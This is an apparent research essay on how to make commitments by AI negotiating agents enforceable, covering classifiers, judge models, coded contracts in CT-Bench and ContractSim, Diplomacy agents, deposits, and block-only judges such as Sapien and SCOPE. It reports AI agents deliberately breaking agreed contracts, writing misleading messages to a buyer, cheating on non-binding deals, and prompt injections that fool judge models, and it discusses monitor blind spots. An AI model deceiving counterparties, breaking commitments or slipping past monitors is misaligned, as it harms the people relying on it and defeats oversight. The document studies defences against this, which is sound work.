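Stopping the agent after three attempts to send a message on the same subject would limit part of this effect. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 63% to about 3% (1 − 0.99³). But someone has to define "the same subject", and the limit doesn't address habits that the agent learned in earlier negotiations. The parties would still have to keep testing the classifier on recent messages, including some that it allowed.

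### What a classifier has in its favour

A defender of classifiers can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion of the regress argument. The policy has to plan, remember and persuade, while a classifier only has to label one message at a time. It needs no tools and no access to the supplier's accounts, so its worst mistake is a wrong label. It is also much simpler to test, because the buyer can give it a message with its context and read the verdict, instead of simulating whole negotiations that can each develop in many ways.

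The parties can also freeze the classifier before they sign. Jin and colleagues' method of comparing fingerprints could then show that the supplier is running the version both sides tested. A frozen classifier with no memory applies the same weights to the hundredth message as to the first. But the policy may change with every training run, so the buyer would have no reason to expect last month's test results to still apply.

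Like a simple filter, a learned classifier has no stake in the bargain, because its training can reward correct labels while the policy's training may reward profitable deals. This advantage depends on who trains the classifier. A supplier that chooses the examples and the threshold could make it lenient on the messages that earn the supplier money. It would be safer for both sides to contribute examples and for the buyer to keep some test messages secret.

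Even if the test messages are secret, there is a tension between openness and security. If both sides can run the classifier as often as they like, the buyer can test it thoroughly, but the supplier can also learn which wordings it allows. Knowing the price cap doesn't help the supplier quote 112, but every error it finds in a classifier gives it a way to break the promise without being blocked.

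Still, a classifier can make the buyer considerably safer. If the agent writes 20 misleading messages in 10,000 and the classifier catches 80% of them, 4 reach the buyer instead of 20. The classifier reduces the risk, whereas the one-line price rule gives a guarantee for every quote that passes through it. Kang and colleagues likewise describe their own system as a safeguard that raises compliance but does not guarantee it. Estimates of how rarely a model fails have a similar limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier estimates for having no guarantee of accuracy and proposes rigorous bounds. Even a rigorous bound is of little use to the buyer if the agent's messages change afterwards.

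### If the classifier and the agent run on the same model

The reply assumes that the classifier catches some of the policy's mistakes, which is less certain if both use the same base model. Suppose the agent writes "Other customers have had 300 a week from us" because its model treats any true statement as honest. A classifier built on the same model may make the same mistake and let the sentence through.

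If 20 in every 10,000 messages are misleading, a classifier that misses 1% of them lets through one misleading message in every 50,000 messages. If the classifier shared enough of the agent's blind spots to miss 30% of the agent's violations, it would let through 30. A test on messages written by people might not reveal this higher miss rate, because people make different mistakes. A change to the model they share could also weaken the agent and the classifier at the same time.

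A judge can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the agent. In the PolicyGuard experiments, where the two normally shared a model, adding the judge increased the number of completed tasks from 23 to 29. When the agent reviewed its own calls with the same written policy and checklist, it completed only 25. A separate call with a narrow task seems to catch some errors that the agent misses even when asked to look for them, although the difference is only four tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a related system that also runs its judge on the agent's model. In that system, ordinary code limits what the judge controls by keeping the record of each request and rejecting any authorisation for a tool that is not on a fixed list.

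The test with GPT-5.4-mini does not show how many errors an agent and a judge share, because the smaller model was both different and weaker. Kang and colleagues used each agent's own model as its judge so that a stronger judge could not make up for a weaker agent. A test that isolates shared errors would compare judges of similar ability from different developers and count the violations each one misses. In the meantime, the buyer can ask the supplier for the judge's miss rate on misleading messages that the supplier's own agent wrote during testing.

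## How do agreements in code and in words compare in experiments?

If the buyer and supplier can state a deal precisely enough, they can write it as code and carry it out without a judge model. CT-Bench, a July 2026 board game for AI agents, compares the two approaches fairly directly. The same agents negotiate the same kind of deal in two versions of the game. In one, a program enforces a coded list of terms, and in the other, a judge model reads the negotiation and decides what the players agreed. The coded deals worked better, though apparently not because the judge made many mistakes.

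### The game and its contracts

In the game from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two players start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. Apart from the two green corners, seven squares are red and seven are blue. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips.

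A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves 10 of the 16 chips, so each player can score 70 and the pair 140. The main measure, normalised joint reward, is the pair's total divided by 140.

The 80 boards come in three types. On 20 independent boards, both players can finish with their own chips. On 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, which are asymmetric, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help.

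In the main version of the game, players cannot hand over chips. They can only promise to pay for some of their partner's later moves, and they may refuse when the time comes. A player who no longer needs help gains 5 points by refusing, much as the supplier gains by raising its price after the buyer has adapted its production line. In games without a contract, players broke 32% of these promises on average.

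Before the first move, the players can spend up to eight turns negotiating one of three contracts:

- **Tile code.** The players agree who will pay for which squares. A language model turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must accept the list. When a player tries to enter a listed square, the program takes the chip from the partner. A partner who has run out of that colour immediately scores zero.
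- **Worded deal.** The players negotiate the same kind of agreement, but nobody turns it into a list. At each turn, a judge model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. If it does, the program transfers the chip.
- **Points code.** Each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points if it reaches the goal. A language model writes the terms as a structured list, both players accept it, and the program moves the points at the end.

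Under the first two contracts, payment for a move is automatic, so a player can't break the deal by doing nothing, as the supplier could by letting its delivery deadline pass.

Six models played against copies of themselves: GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5, LLaMA Maverick, LLaMA Scout, and two sizes of Qwen-3. The larger Qwen model also judged every game. The players were told to be selfish and given the best route for each side, so the game tests bargaining more than route-finding.

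### Scores under each contract

The table gives the normalised joint reward over all 80 boards.

| Model | No contract | Tile code | Worded deal | Points code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
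| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The margins of error on the means are 0.02 to 0.03, so only the tile code clearly differs from playing without a contract. Nearly all of its gain comes from the three models that scored worst without a contract. The other three were already cooperating well, and the tile code changed their scores by 0.02 at most. Worded deals also helped the three weak cooperators but lowered the other models' scores, with Maverick falling from 0.97 to 0.77. The tile code beat the worded deal for all six models.

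The gap between code and worded agreements is wider on the mutually dependent boards, where neither player can finish alone. Both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the tile code and 46% with a worded deal. On the asymmetric boards, the tile code raised the blue player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the score of the red player, who never needed help.

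Wyse and colleagues also tested a version in which players swap chips on the spot, so nobody has to rely on a promise. The tile code raised the mean only from 0.81 to 0.84, which suggests that most of its value in the main version comes from making promises binding. Worded deals lowered the mean to 0.73.

Most of these figures come from a single game per board, model and contract. For GPT-4.1, the team played every board five times, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same. The share of games in which both players finished changed by about 3 percentage points or less under the two coded contracts but by 10 percentage points under worded deals, so individual results for worded deals are less reliable.

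### Why the worded deals did worse

Mistakes by the judge are the most obvious possible explanation. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved as part of a deal and found 3 errors. In each, the judge had confused a square with a nearby one. In one game, for example, the deal covered the second and third squares of a row, and the judge approved a move to the first.

They report no such check of the moves that the judge refused, so the 0.26% error rate among approvals doesn't show how often the judge refused a move that the deal covered. If it had wrongly refused 200 moves, the audit would still have found the same 3 errors, but the judge would have missed about 15% of the covered moves (200 of 1,352). Such mistakes matter because they leave a player without the right chip stuck.

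Some indirect evidence suggests that wrongful refusals were uncommon. In the version with direct swaps, players on mutually dependent boards made about 2.6 moves per game under the contract, whether it was in code or in words. If the judge had often refused moves that the contract covered, players should have made fewer such moves under contracts in words, unless those contracts also promised more squares.

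Wyse and colleagues instead trace the shortfall to what the players did after agreeing. On a mutually dependent board, the players need four chips from each other in total. The average contract supplied only about 2.6, so they had to arrange further trades during the game. They proposed 3.0 trades per game and accepted 1.4 under the tile code, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under worded deals. When a model declined to trade, it cited the contract as a reason in its written reasoning in 94% of cases under worded deals and 74% under the tile code.

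The players apparently treated a deal written in words as if it settled everything. The drop in trading is well supported, but this explanation for it is weaker because it relies on the models' own written reasoning.

The two contracts differ in more than their format. With the tile code, both players receive a short list of squares, have to confirm it, and can consult it for the rest of the game. A player can see from the list that it still lacks a red chip for the last row, while a player with a worded deal has to work this out from a long conversation full of rejected offers. To test whether the list explains the difference, the experimenters could show it to players with worded deals and still let the judge enforce the conversation. If trading recovered, the benefit would come from the list, not from enforcement by code.

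In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, listing the exact terms made errors easy to find before the agreement was enforced. The red player offered to pay a red chip for a square that was blue. The blue player caught the mistake but then asked for a red chip for the green goal square, which it later corrected. The final list had six entries, each naming a square, a colour and who pays.

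So the coded deals also depend on a language model, which writes the list. But if the model misreads the tile agreement, the players can reject the list before the game starts, whereas a player discovers the judge's misreading of a worded deal only during play. Similarly, a supplier and buyer have to trust a model much less if it drafts rules for both sides to check than if it gives verdicts during performance. The regress argument about learned checkers has little force against the drafting model, because the parties rely on the list they have read and not on the model that wrote it.

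### An exact contract that changed little

The points contract concerns an outcome, whether a player reaches the goal, but a few lines of code can enforce it because the game records that outcome exactly, as a trusted warehouse count would for the stock promise. The contract has no semantic gap, but the mean score rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

The contract only gives each player a reason to want the other to finish. Players can still break their promises to pay for each other's moves as easily as before. In one negotiation on a mutually dependent board, GPT-4.1 proposed that each player receive 10 points when the other finishes. Suppose a player under that contract no longer needs help, but its partner still needs two chips. The player would spend 10 points paying for both moves and receive 10 when the partner arrives, so it gains nothing by helping.

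A larger payment would give a stronger incentive, and players on asymmetric boards often agreed to lopsided terms. In 39% of these cases, only one player would receive anything. Even so, GPT-4.1 accepted every points contract, and both of its copies finished in 46% of games, compared with 43% without a contract. The contract worked somewhat better where one player controlled the last squares before the goal. That player broke 21% of its promises, down from 30%.

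A buyer choosing between contracts should therefore consider both what usually goes wrong and what a program can check. In this game, the usual problem is that players don't pay for a move when their partner needs it. The tile code deals with that directly, while the points code checks a fact at the end that nobody would have disputed.

### Reliable and unreliable partners

A model that plays a copy of itself always faces a partner about as trustworthy as it is, but the supplier and buyer may not be equally trustworthy. Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises that came due, while Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of 102 when it moved first.

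The table adds up the two players' average scores, out of a possible 140. Each entry comes from only 20 boards.

| First player and partner | No contract | Tile code | Worded deal | Points code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 130.0 | 120.0 | 97.3 | 131.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 133.5 | 119.8 | 73.7 | 127.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 8.0 | 101.2 | 43.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 113.7 | 78.8 | 38.5 |

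The tile code lowered the pair's score by 10 to 14 points when the partner was reliable, but raised it by 59 to 93 when the partner was unreliable. It is therefore most useful to a player who can't tell in advance which kind of partner it has. The worded deal also helped against Qwen, but much less, and it did serious damage with Haiku. The points code didn't help against Qwen, which fits the explanation that it left the breakable promises in place.

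### What a 4 × 4 board leaves out

The comparison favours code because any deal about chips and squares fits in a short list, so translating it into code loses almost nothing. Every fact that decides whether a move falls under the deal is on the board. The supplier's promise not to mislead the buyer could not become such a list, and CT-Bench does not measure how a judge would handle it. Wyse and colleagues expect precise contracts to do worse when the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

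The players also knew unusually much about each other. When the team hid each GPT-4.1 player's position, chips and best route from the other during negotiation, the stronger player on asymmetric boards gained a net 5.1 points from the points contract instead of 12.9. A supplier and buyer normally hide their costs from each other, so they may agree on quite different terms from those in the main experiment.

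Results from six models, all from 2025, don't settle how stronger agents would behave. The harm from worded deals looks like a mistake that a better planner could avoid by counting the chips it still needs. But Haiku and Maverick, which cooperated best without a contract, lost the most from worded deals, so the harm did not simply shrink as the models got better at the game. The advantage of an agreed list may well last longer, because it doesn't depend on the agents being careless. The size of the gap, 0.89 against 0.75, probably won't carry over to other settings.

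### Easy terms that stronger models broke

ContractSim, the supply-contract simulation by Sajja and colleagues, uses more recent models and a more realistic deal, but nothing enforces the contract. In the main setting, a caterer delivers pizzas, pasta and soup in five production weeks, and the customer pays in six instalments. One contract requires two of each dish in every production week, at $10 per pizza, $5 per pasta and $3 per soup, for a total of $180.

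A program uses fixed rules to identify violations. Each week, it compares what a party delivered or paid with the schedule, after applying any special clauses. For example, a substitution clause lets the caterer replace dishes at a rate of one pizza to two pastas or four soups, as long as at least one of each arrives. A delivery of one pizza, four pastas and two soups keeps the contract because the two extra pastas make up for the missing pizza, but the same delivery with only three pastas violates it.

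Applying these rules doesn't require interpreting any prose. For the performance tests, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 sets of structured terms and wrote each one out in words for the agents. They used a language model to translate words into structured terms only when agents had negotiated their own contracts. In a manual check, all 159 agreements had been translated correctly.

That is a good result for translation, but the instructions made the task easier by telling the negotiators to state every price, quantity and payment explicitly. The translator also recognises only four kinds of special clause, so the program would not have applied any other remedy in the written agreement. A supplier and buyer using such a translator would need to check the structured version for missing clauses before signing.

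The customer's side of the contract is particularly easy to keep, since the customer only has to pay scheduled amounts within its budget. As the customer, a simple program that followed the contract as long as its partner did never broke it first, while Claude Opus 5 did in 27% of games, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%. The caterer faces changing ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries in most of the environments, but the program broke the contract in only 2.8% of games in that role, compared with 16 to 42% for the models.

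Misunderstanding explains few of these breaches. The preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning labelled, on average across the models, 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate and 6.4% as misreadings of the terms. For suppliers, 8.8% were misreadings and about a third came from poor planning. The analysis excluded 63 breaches that GPT-5.6 Sol committed as the customer because they had no usable reasoning. Still, the terms were so explicit that clearer wording could hardly have prevented most of the breaches.

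A program with access to the customer's money could have enforced these payment agreements, much as a filter can ship overdue goods itself. It could make each payment on its due date, including the last one, which GPT-5.6 Sol tended to withhold (only $6 in the $180 contract). Nobody has yet run these models with such a filter, so the benefit of enforcement for stronger agents is an inference from the two experiments together.

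### Contracts that change rewards

Reinforcement learning has an earlier, more general version of the points contract. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a contract as a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the state of the game and the actions they take. The transfers always sum to zero. One agent proposes the contract, any other agent can veto it, and all agents can still choose any action afterwards.

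Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both end up with −2. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator, a lone defector gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and its partner gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. It gives −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both players therefore cooperate under the contract, and both want to sign it because they would otherwise get −2.

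An agent cannot break such a contract, because it requires no particular action. It only changes what each action is worth, through transfers that the game applies automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises their total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

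The theorem requires that the game be fully observed and that contracts can set a separate transfer for every combination of state and actions. It therefore assumes away two parts of the semantic gap, missing information and limits on a rule's length. If every deviation by an agent leads to a recognisably different next state, the contract can rely on states alone, but it may still need a separate entry for every pair of states. For the supplier's promise about delays, the contract would need information about why a delivery was late. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the gains are shared fairly. In the proof, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain.

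Christoffersen and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier contracts that bind agents to particular actions. In their example, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and the cleaner gets no direct benefit. An agent would refuse a contract that only bound it to clean, but would accept one that paid it for each square it cleaned. The designer doesn't have to program a cleaning routine, because the agent can learn one from the payments.

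### Binding moves and free talk in Diplomacy

Two systems from 2022 tried opposite approaches in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Promises are not binding under the normal rules.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind gave their agents a formal language for agreements. A contract between two agents restricts the moves each may make on the coming turn, for example by ruling out an attack on the other's territory. When contracts are binding, an agent can choose only from the allowed moves, so checking a contract means comparing an order with a list of those moves. Agents that could negotiate in this way did better than agents that could not.

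The team also tested agreements that were not binding. Agents that signed agreements and then played whatever suited them best gained a clear advantage over honest negotiators. Other agents reduced this advantage by refusing to deal with a cheat or by punishing it later in the game. These responses work only if agents meet repeatedly and notice the breach, whereas a restriction on legal moves works even on the last turn.

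Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English. According to *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), it played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. A planning component chose its intended moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Learned filters screened out messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or seemed likely to hurt Cicero's position.

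These filters checked meaning in ways a keyword list cannot, but they served Cicero rather than the player who received the message. Even if a message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, it was not binding, because the planner could choose different moves before the turn ended. A buyer dealing with a supplier's agent that has similar filters would need to know whose interests the filters protect and whether anything requires the agent's later actions to match its messages.

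## How can a commitment be designed so that more of it is checkable?

A program could enforce the deals in CT-Bench because they were about chips and squares. The supplier's promise not to delay deliveries in order to raise the price is about a motive, which never appears in the trace. The parties can still redesign the promise by replacing it with one that a program can check, settling it with money afterwards, limiting a judge model to blocking actions, or breaking one vague question into several narrow ones.

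### Promising something easier to check

A proxy commitment is a checkable promise that stands in for the promise the parties care about. Instead of promising not to delay orders to raise the price, the supplier could promise to dispatch every order within two days. The filter then needs only a one-line rule that compares the time of the order with the time the carrier scans the goods at the supplier's gate, and nobody has to work out why an order was late. The parties use their judgement earlier, when they choose the proxy and the limit.

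Dispatch is a better measure than arrival because the supplier controls it. If the supplier promised an arrival time instead, a traffic jam could make the delivery late, and a buyer compensated for late goods might delay accepting them.

Suppose the supplier handles 1,000 orders in a year. It takes more than two days to ship 40 of them, 10 because it wants to sell express handling and 30 because of broken machines or missing materials. It holds back 5 other orders for money but still ships them within two days.

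| Reason | Dispatched within two days | Dispatched later |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier delays to get more money | 5 | 10 |
| Any other reason, or no delay | 955 | 30 |

The rule flags 10 of the 15 strategic delays as breaches, but it also flags 30 innocent ones. So the supplier delayed only 25% of the flagged orders on purpose. A one-day limit would catch some of the other 5 strategic delays but flag more innocent ones, while a three-day limit would flag fewer innocent delays but miss more strategic ones.

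These numbers come from records made before the contract, when the supplier had not yet adapted to the rule. Once the rule is in force, the supplier can hold goods for 47 hours and sell express handling to a buyer who needs them in 24. Some of the 10 strategic delays would then move into the left-hand column, and the rule would catch a smaller share of them. The supplier could also meet the rule by getting a half-empty crate scanned on time.

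Another proxy targets the profit from delaying. The supplier could promise never to charge for express handling on an order whose delivery date it has postponed. The trace records both events, so this rule is also short. In the earlier example, a supplier with a working machine earned 48 per unit by delaying and selling express handling, compared with 30 for delivering on time. Without the express fee, it would earn 28 by delaying, so it would deliver on time. A supplier with a broken machine could still postpone the order without breaking any promise.

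This proxy probably suits the buyer better than the two-day limit, but it prevents the buyer from paying for faster delivery after a real breakdown, even if both sides would like that. It also blocks only one way for the supplier to profit from delaying the goods. The supplier could ask for a longer contract instead.

### A ban on purposes with a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which most countries have joined, combines a promise about purpose with rules that inspectors can check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone made, stored or used it for a purpose the treaty allows. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* applies this test to chlorine, which has many everyday uses but becomes a weapon when someone releases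 it to hurt people. The test also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

Inspectors can't tell what a chemical is for by looking at a storage tank, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. Its definition of a toxic chemical, which the OPCW reproduces, is much broader than the schedules and refers to them only as lists for verification. *Fundamental Provisions*, a page from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says that the choice of chemicals reflects their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial use. Plants that handle scheduled chemicals are open to verification, as are some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

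Parts of this system can be checked against a number, as a price cap can. For the most dangerous schedule, a country may hold at most one tonne in total and must declare any site that makes more than 100 grams a year.

A listed chemical can be legal. According to OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018), Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have been or could be used as weapons, but that industry may also produce in large quantities for permitted purposes. Chlorine is in none of the three schedules but can still be a weapon. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the ban itself depends on a chemical's purpose.

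The buyer and supplier could copy this structure by keeping the promise about motives in the contract and using the two-day limit only to trigger an inspection. The supplier would then have to show its maintenance and stock records for each of the 40 late orders. If the records were accurate and complete, an inspector could clear the 30 innocent delays and identify the 10 strategic ones. The 5 strategic delays within the two-day limit would trigger no inspection, but they would still break the contract, and the buyer could pursue them if evidence turned up later.

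This is fairer to the supplier than treating every late order as a breach, but it again requires judgement, as well as more trust. The supplier controls its maintenance log, so it could falsify the log more easily than a carrier's scan. Countries have a permanent organisation to carry out inspections, but the buyer and supplier would have to find and pay an inspector and agree on what the inspector may see.

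### Settling with a deposit

Another way to deal with the 30 innocent delays is to charge the supplier for lateness without calling it bad faith. As with stock shortages, a program can pay the buyer from a deposit that the supplier leaves with a third party. In this case, it pays a fixed amount for each late order and returns what remains to the supplier when the contract ends.

Suppose every order is for 100 units. A supplier with a working machine gains 18 per unit from a strategic delay (48 − 30), so having to pay the buyer 20 per unit makes any such delay beyond two days unprofitable. The 30 innocent delays still cost the supplier 60,000 a year (30 × 100 × 20), or 0.60 per unit across all 100,000 units. The supplier can build this into its price as long as the price stays under the cap of 100. The buyer gets some compensation whatever the reason for the delay.

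The program only compares a measurement with a limit and transfers money. The parties have to choose a measurement that is verifiable, not merely observable, and they have to trust whoever reports it, who acts as an oracle. To set the penalty, they also have to estimate what the supplier could gain from a breach. If another customer offers an extra 25 per unit for immediate delivery, the supplier will pay the penalty of 20 and let the buyer wait.

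The size of the deposit limits what it can deter. With 10,000 in the account, a supplier that can earn 15,000 by holding back one large order in the last week of the contract still gains 5,000 after losing the deposit. A larger deposit ties up more of the supplier's money for the whole year. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal framework for AI agents in which two firms agree in advance whether recourse takes the form of a guarantee, escrow or insurance. Insurance could cover losses beyond what the supplier can deposit, though the insurer would want its own evidence about the agent.

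Deposits work best for small, frequent and measurable losses, because a payment made afterwards cannot undo the harm. It cannot bring back a customer who left because the production line stopped. If the supplier's agent leaks the news that the buyer's backup plant has closed, no payment makes the news secret again. If a misleading message persuades the buyer to build a second production line, the deposit would have to be as large as the cost of that line to cover the loss. For large or irreversible losses, the buyer needs a safeguard that acts before the damage occurs.

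### A judge model that can only block

When a promise depends on meaning, preventing a breach usually requires a model's judgement. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google, describes a way to limit the damage when that judgement is wrong. Fixed rules determine which actions are possible, and a judge model can only remove actions from that set.

In one example, an agent has to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. The rules require it to read the file first and then allow it to send a single email, only to Alice's address. A program can check all of this but not whether the summary is faithful, so a judge model receives the file and the draft and answers only that question. If an instruction hidden in the file tricks the judge into approving a false summary, the agent still can't email anyone else or send a second message.

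Let R be the set of actions that the rules permit and J the set that the judge approves. The agent can take only actions in

R ∩ J, and R ∩ J ⊆ R whatever J is.

A judge that approves everything leaves the agent with R, the same actions it would have without a judge. This guarantee disappears if the judge can also grant exceptions, because the agent can then take any action in R ∪ J, and a fooled judge could let it do anything.

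Tiffany and colleagues tested their rules in the worst case, where an attacker fully controls the agent and every check by a judge passes. Across four models, the rules alone ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with 32 software applications, they ruled out 62.5 to 85% of 40 attacks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 22.5 to 35% of those on Toolathlon. With the rules, agents finished only 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without any rules.

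The remaining attacks matter for the promise not to mislead because more than four in five of them, on both benchmarks, depended on meaning. Usually the agent was allowed to write a file, a message or a final answer, and the harm was in the text. So this design firmly limits where money and goods can go, but not what the agent's words convey.

The supplier's filter would have the same strength and weakness. Suppose its rules cap every quote at 100 and attach the true capacity figure to every message, while a judge model checks each message for misleading claims. If the judge wrongly approves "Other customers have had 300 a week from us", the price stays under the cap and the buyer still receives the true capacity figure of 200. But if the buyer believes that claim instead of the figure, the rules don't limit the resulting harm.

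Asking the supplier to install Sapien would not be enough for the buyer either. Sapien uses a language model to write new rules for each task, based on the user's request and the tool descriptions. The model normally reads no outside data, so an attacker can't plant instructions that change the rules. But if the user tells the agent to follow an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page, Sapien writes further rules from that source, and an attacker who has altered the source can change those rules. The larger problem for the buyer is that Sapien protects users from their own agents and takes the users' requests as given. If the supplier asked its agent to quote 129, the rules would permit a quote of 129. The buyer needs rules that both sides fixed before signing, with a judge that can only narrow them.

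### Why a veto does not help with a duty

This design, like any filter that only blocks actions, cannot enforce a promise to act. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien provides safety but not liveness, the computer science term for a guarantee that something good eventually happens. If a planted instruction persuades the agent to stop working, it makes no forbidden call for the filter to block.

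A judge can cause a party to breach a duty. If a judge has to approve the shipping order that the filter sends for overdue goods on day 5, wrongly rejecting it stops the shipment. A supplier who wants to delay would then benefit from a judge that is too strict, and could word the order to look suspicious. The parties should therefore not let the judge veto actions that the contract requires, and should use ordinary rules to check them, for example by comparing the address and quantity with the original order.

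### Access rules and semantic checks at Google

One commercial product, Google Cloud's "semantic governance policy" for companies' agents, already keeps the two kinds of check separate. An administrator writes rules in plain English. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a language model reads the rules, the conversation and the user's request, then allows or denies the call, giving a reason for each denial. Ordinary access rules still determine which tools and servers the agent can reach. The semantic check can block an email from an agent that has permission to send email, but it can't give an agent permission it lacks.

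Some of Google Cloud's examples would be better as ordinary rules. One instructs a language model to accept refund requests only when the amount is $80 or less. A one-line program would apply this limit correctly every time, while a language model could err on any call, and Google Cloud's description gives no error rates. Writing the limit in English saves an administrator from changing code, which may justify the risk of error within one firm. A counterparty doesn't benefit from that convenience, so it should ask for the program.

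### Splitting a vague question

A judge model is easier to check if it answers narrow questions and a program combines the answers. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method that turns a written policy into such a program. Ordinary code, called extractors, pulls out exact facts, such as the number of words in a message. A cheap language model answers small questions, mostly yes-or-no ones. Further code decides which text each question applies to and turns the answers into a verdict.

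For example, one written policy says that a support agent should hand a customer over to a person if the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. The program asks the cheap model whether the customer has done this over the whole conversation. It separately asks whether the agent handed the customer over in its last reply. The agent acted correctly if the two answers match.

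A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program and revises it over several rounds. In each round, it also generates cases where the program and the written policy are likely to disagree. A case enters the training set only if a separate reading of the full policy gives the same label.

The table compares three ways of applying the policies in four test tasks. The methods in the first two columns use the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano. The last task can have several correct answers at once, so its scores measure overlap with the correct set.

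| Task | Small model, one question | Small model, SCOPE program | GPT-5.5, one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of fitness messages | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Check whether a support agent escalated correctly | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Check a research agent's plan | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Find the dashboard items a user means | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Splitting the question helped the small model a lot, but GPT-5.5, using a single question and much more computation, did better on every task. Mazza and Levi also ran the same programs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a stronger but still inexpensive model, which beat GPT-5.5 on the second and fourth tasks. Mazza and Levi work for the company that developed the method, and the tests had between 71 and 286 cases each.

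The programs were also more consistent. When Mazza and Levi repeated the fourth task five times, two inexpensive models running the program changed their answer at least once on 5 to 7% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so on 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Consistency matters to a buyer because a test result is of little use if the same message might get a different verdict tomorrow. However, a consistent program can still make the same mistake every time.

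An accuracy of 82 to 87% is too low for blocking messages automatically. If the program misjudged 15% of the 9,980 honest messages in the earlier example, it would block about 1,500 of them. Many of the test cases were deliberately difficult, so the error rate on routine messages should be lower, but the parties would have to measure it.

### Three questions about capacity

The supplier and buyer could split the promise not to mislead in this way. Pitis and colleagues' verifier also answers separate questions, but here code adds the exact comparisons. With a true capacity of 200 units a week, the program could block a message in any of three cases:

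- The message says that the supplier can deliver a certain volume, and that volume is above 200.
- The message mentions a volume above 200, such as a past delivery, without stating the current capacity.
- The buyer has written that it expects more than 200, and neither this message nor an earlier one corrects it.

This covers all three of the earlier misleading messages. "We can deliver 300 a week" falls under the first case, "Other customers have had 300 a week from us" under the second, and "Thirty days", sent to a buyer who is planning on 300, under the third. The honest correction "We can't deliver 300 a week, only 200" passes. If the buyer asks about past deliveries, the agent can mention the 300 as long as it adds that the limit is now 200.

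A model still has to identify claims, expectations and corrections. If it gets each of three answers right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 91% of the time (0.97³). The list can also be incomplete. For example, "We always find a way for customers who are growing" names no volume but may still persuade the buyer that 300 is possible.

Mazza and Levi show how such gaps arise in early versions of their programs. In the escalation task, a customer asked for a refund because a blender had not arrived, then learned that someone had signed for it, and asked again twice. Under the written policy, a message does not count as a repeat if it brings new information that changes the situation. The small question narrowed this exception to information that changes what the customer needs, so the program counted three repeats and reached the wrong verdict.

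In another case, the code was at fault. The critic of fitness messages rejected a message for having more than one sentence, but gave a made-up description of the sentences as evidence. The program confirmed that the message had two sentences but never compared the evidence with it.

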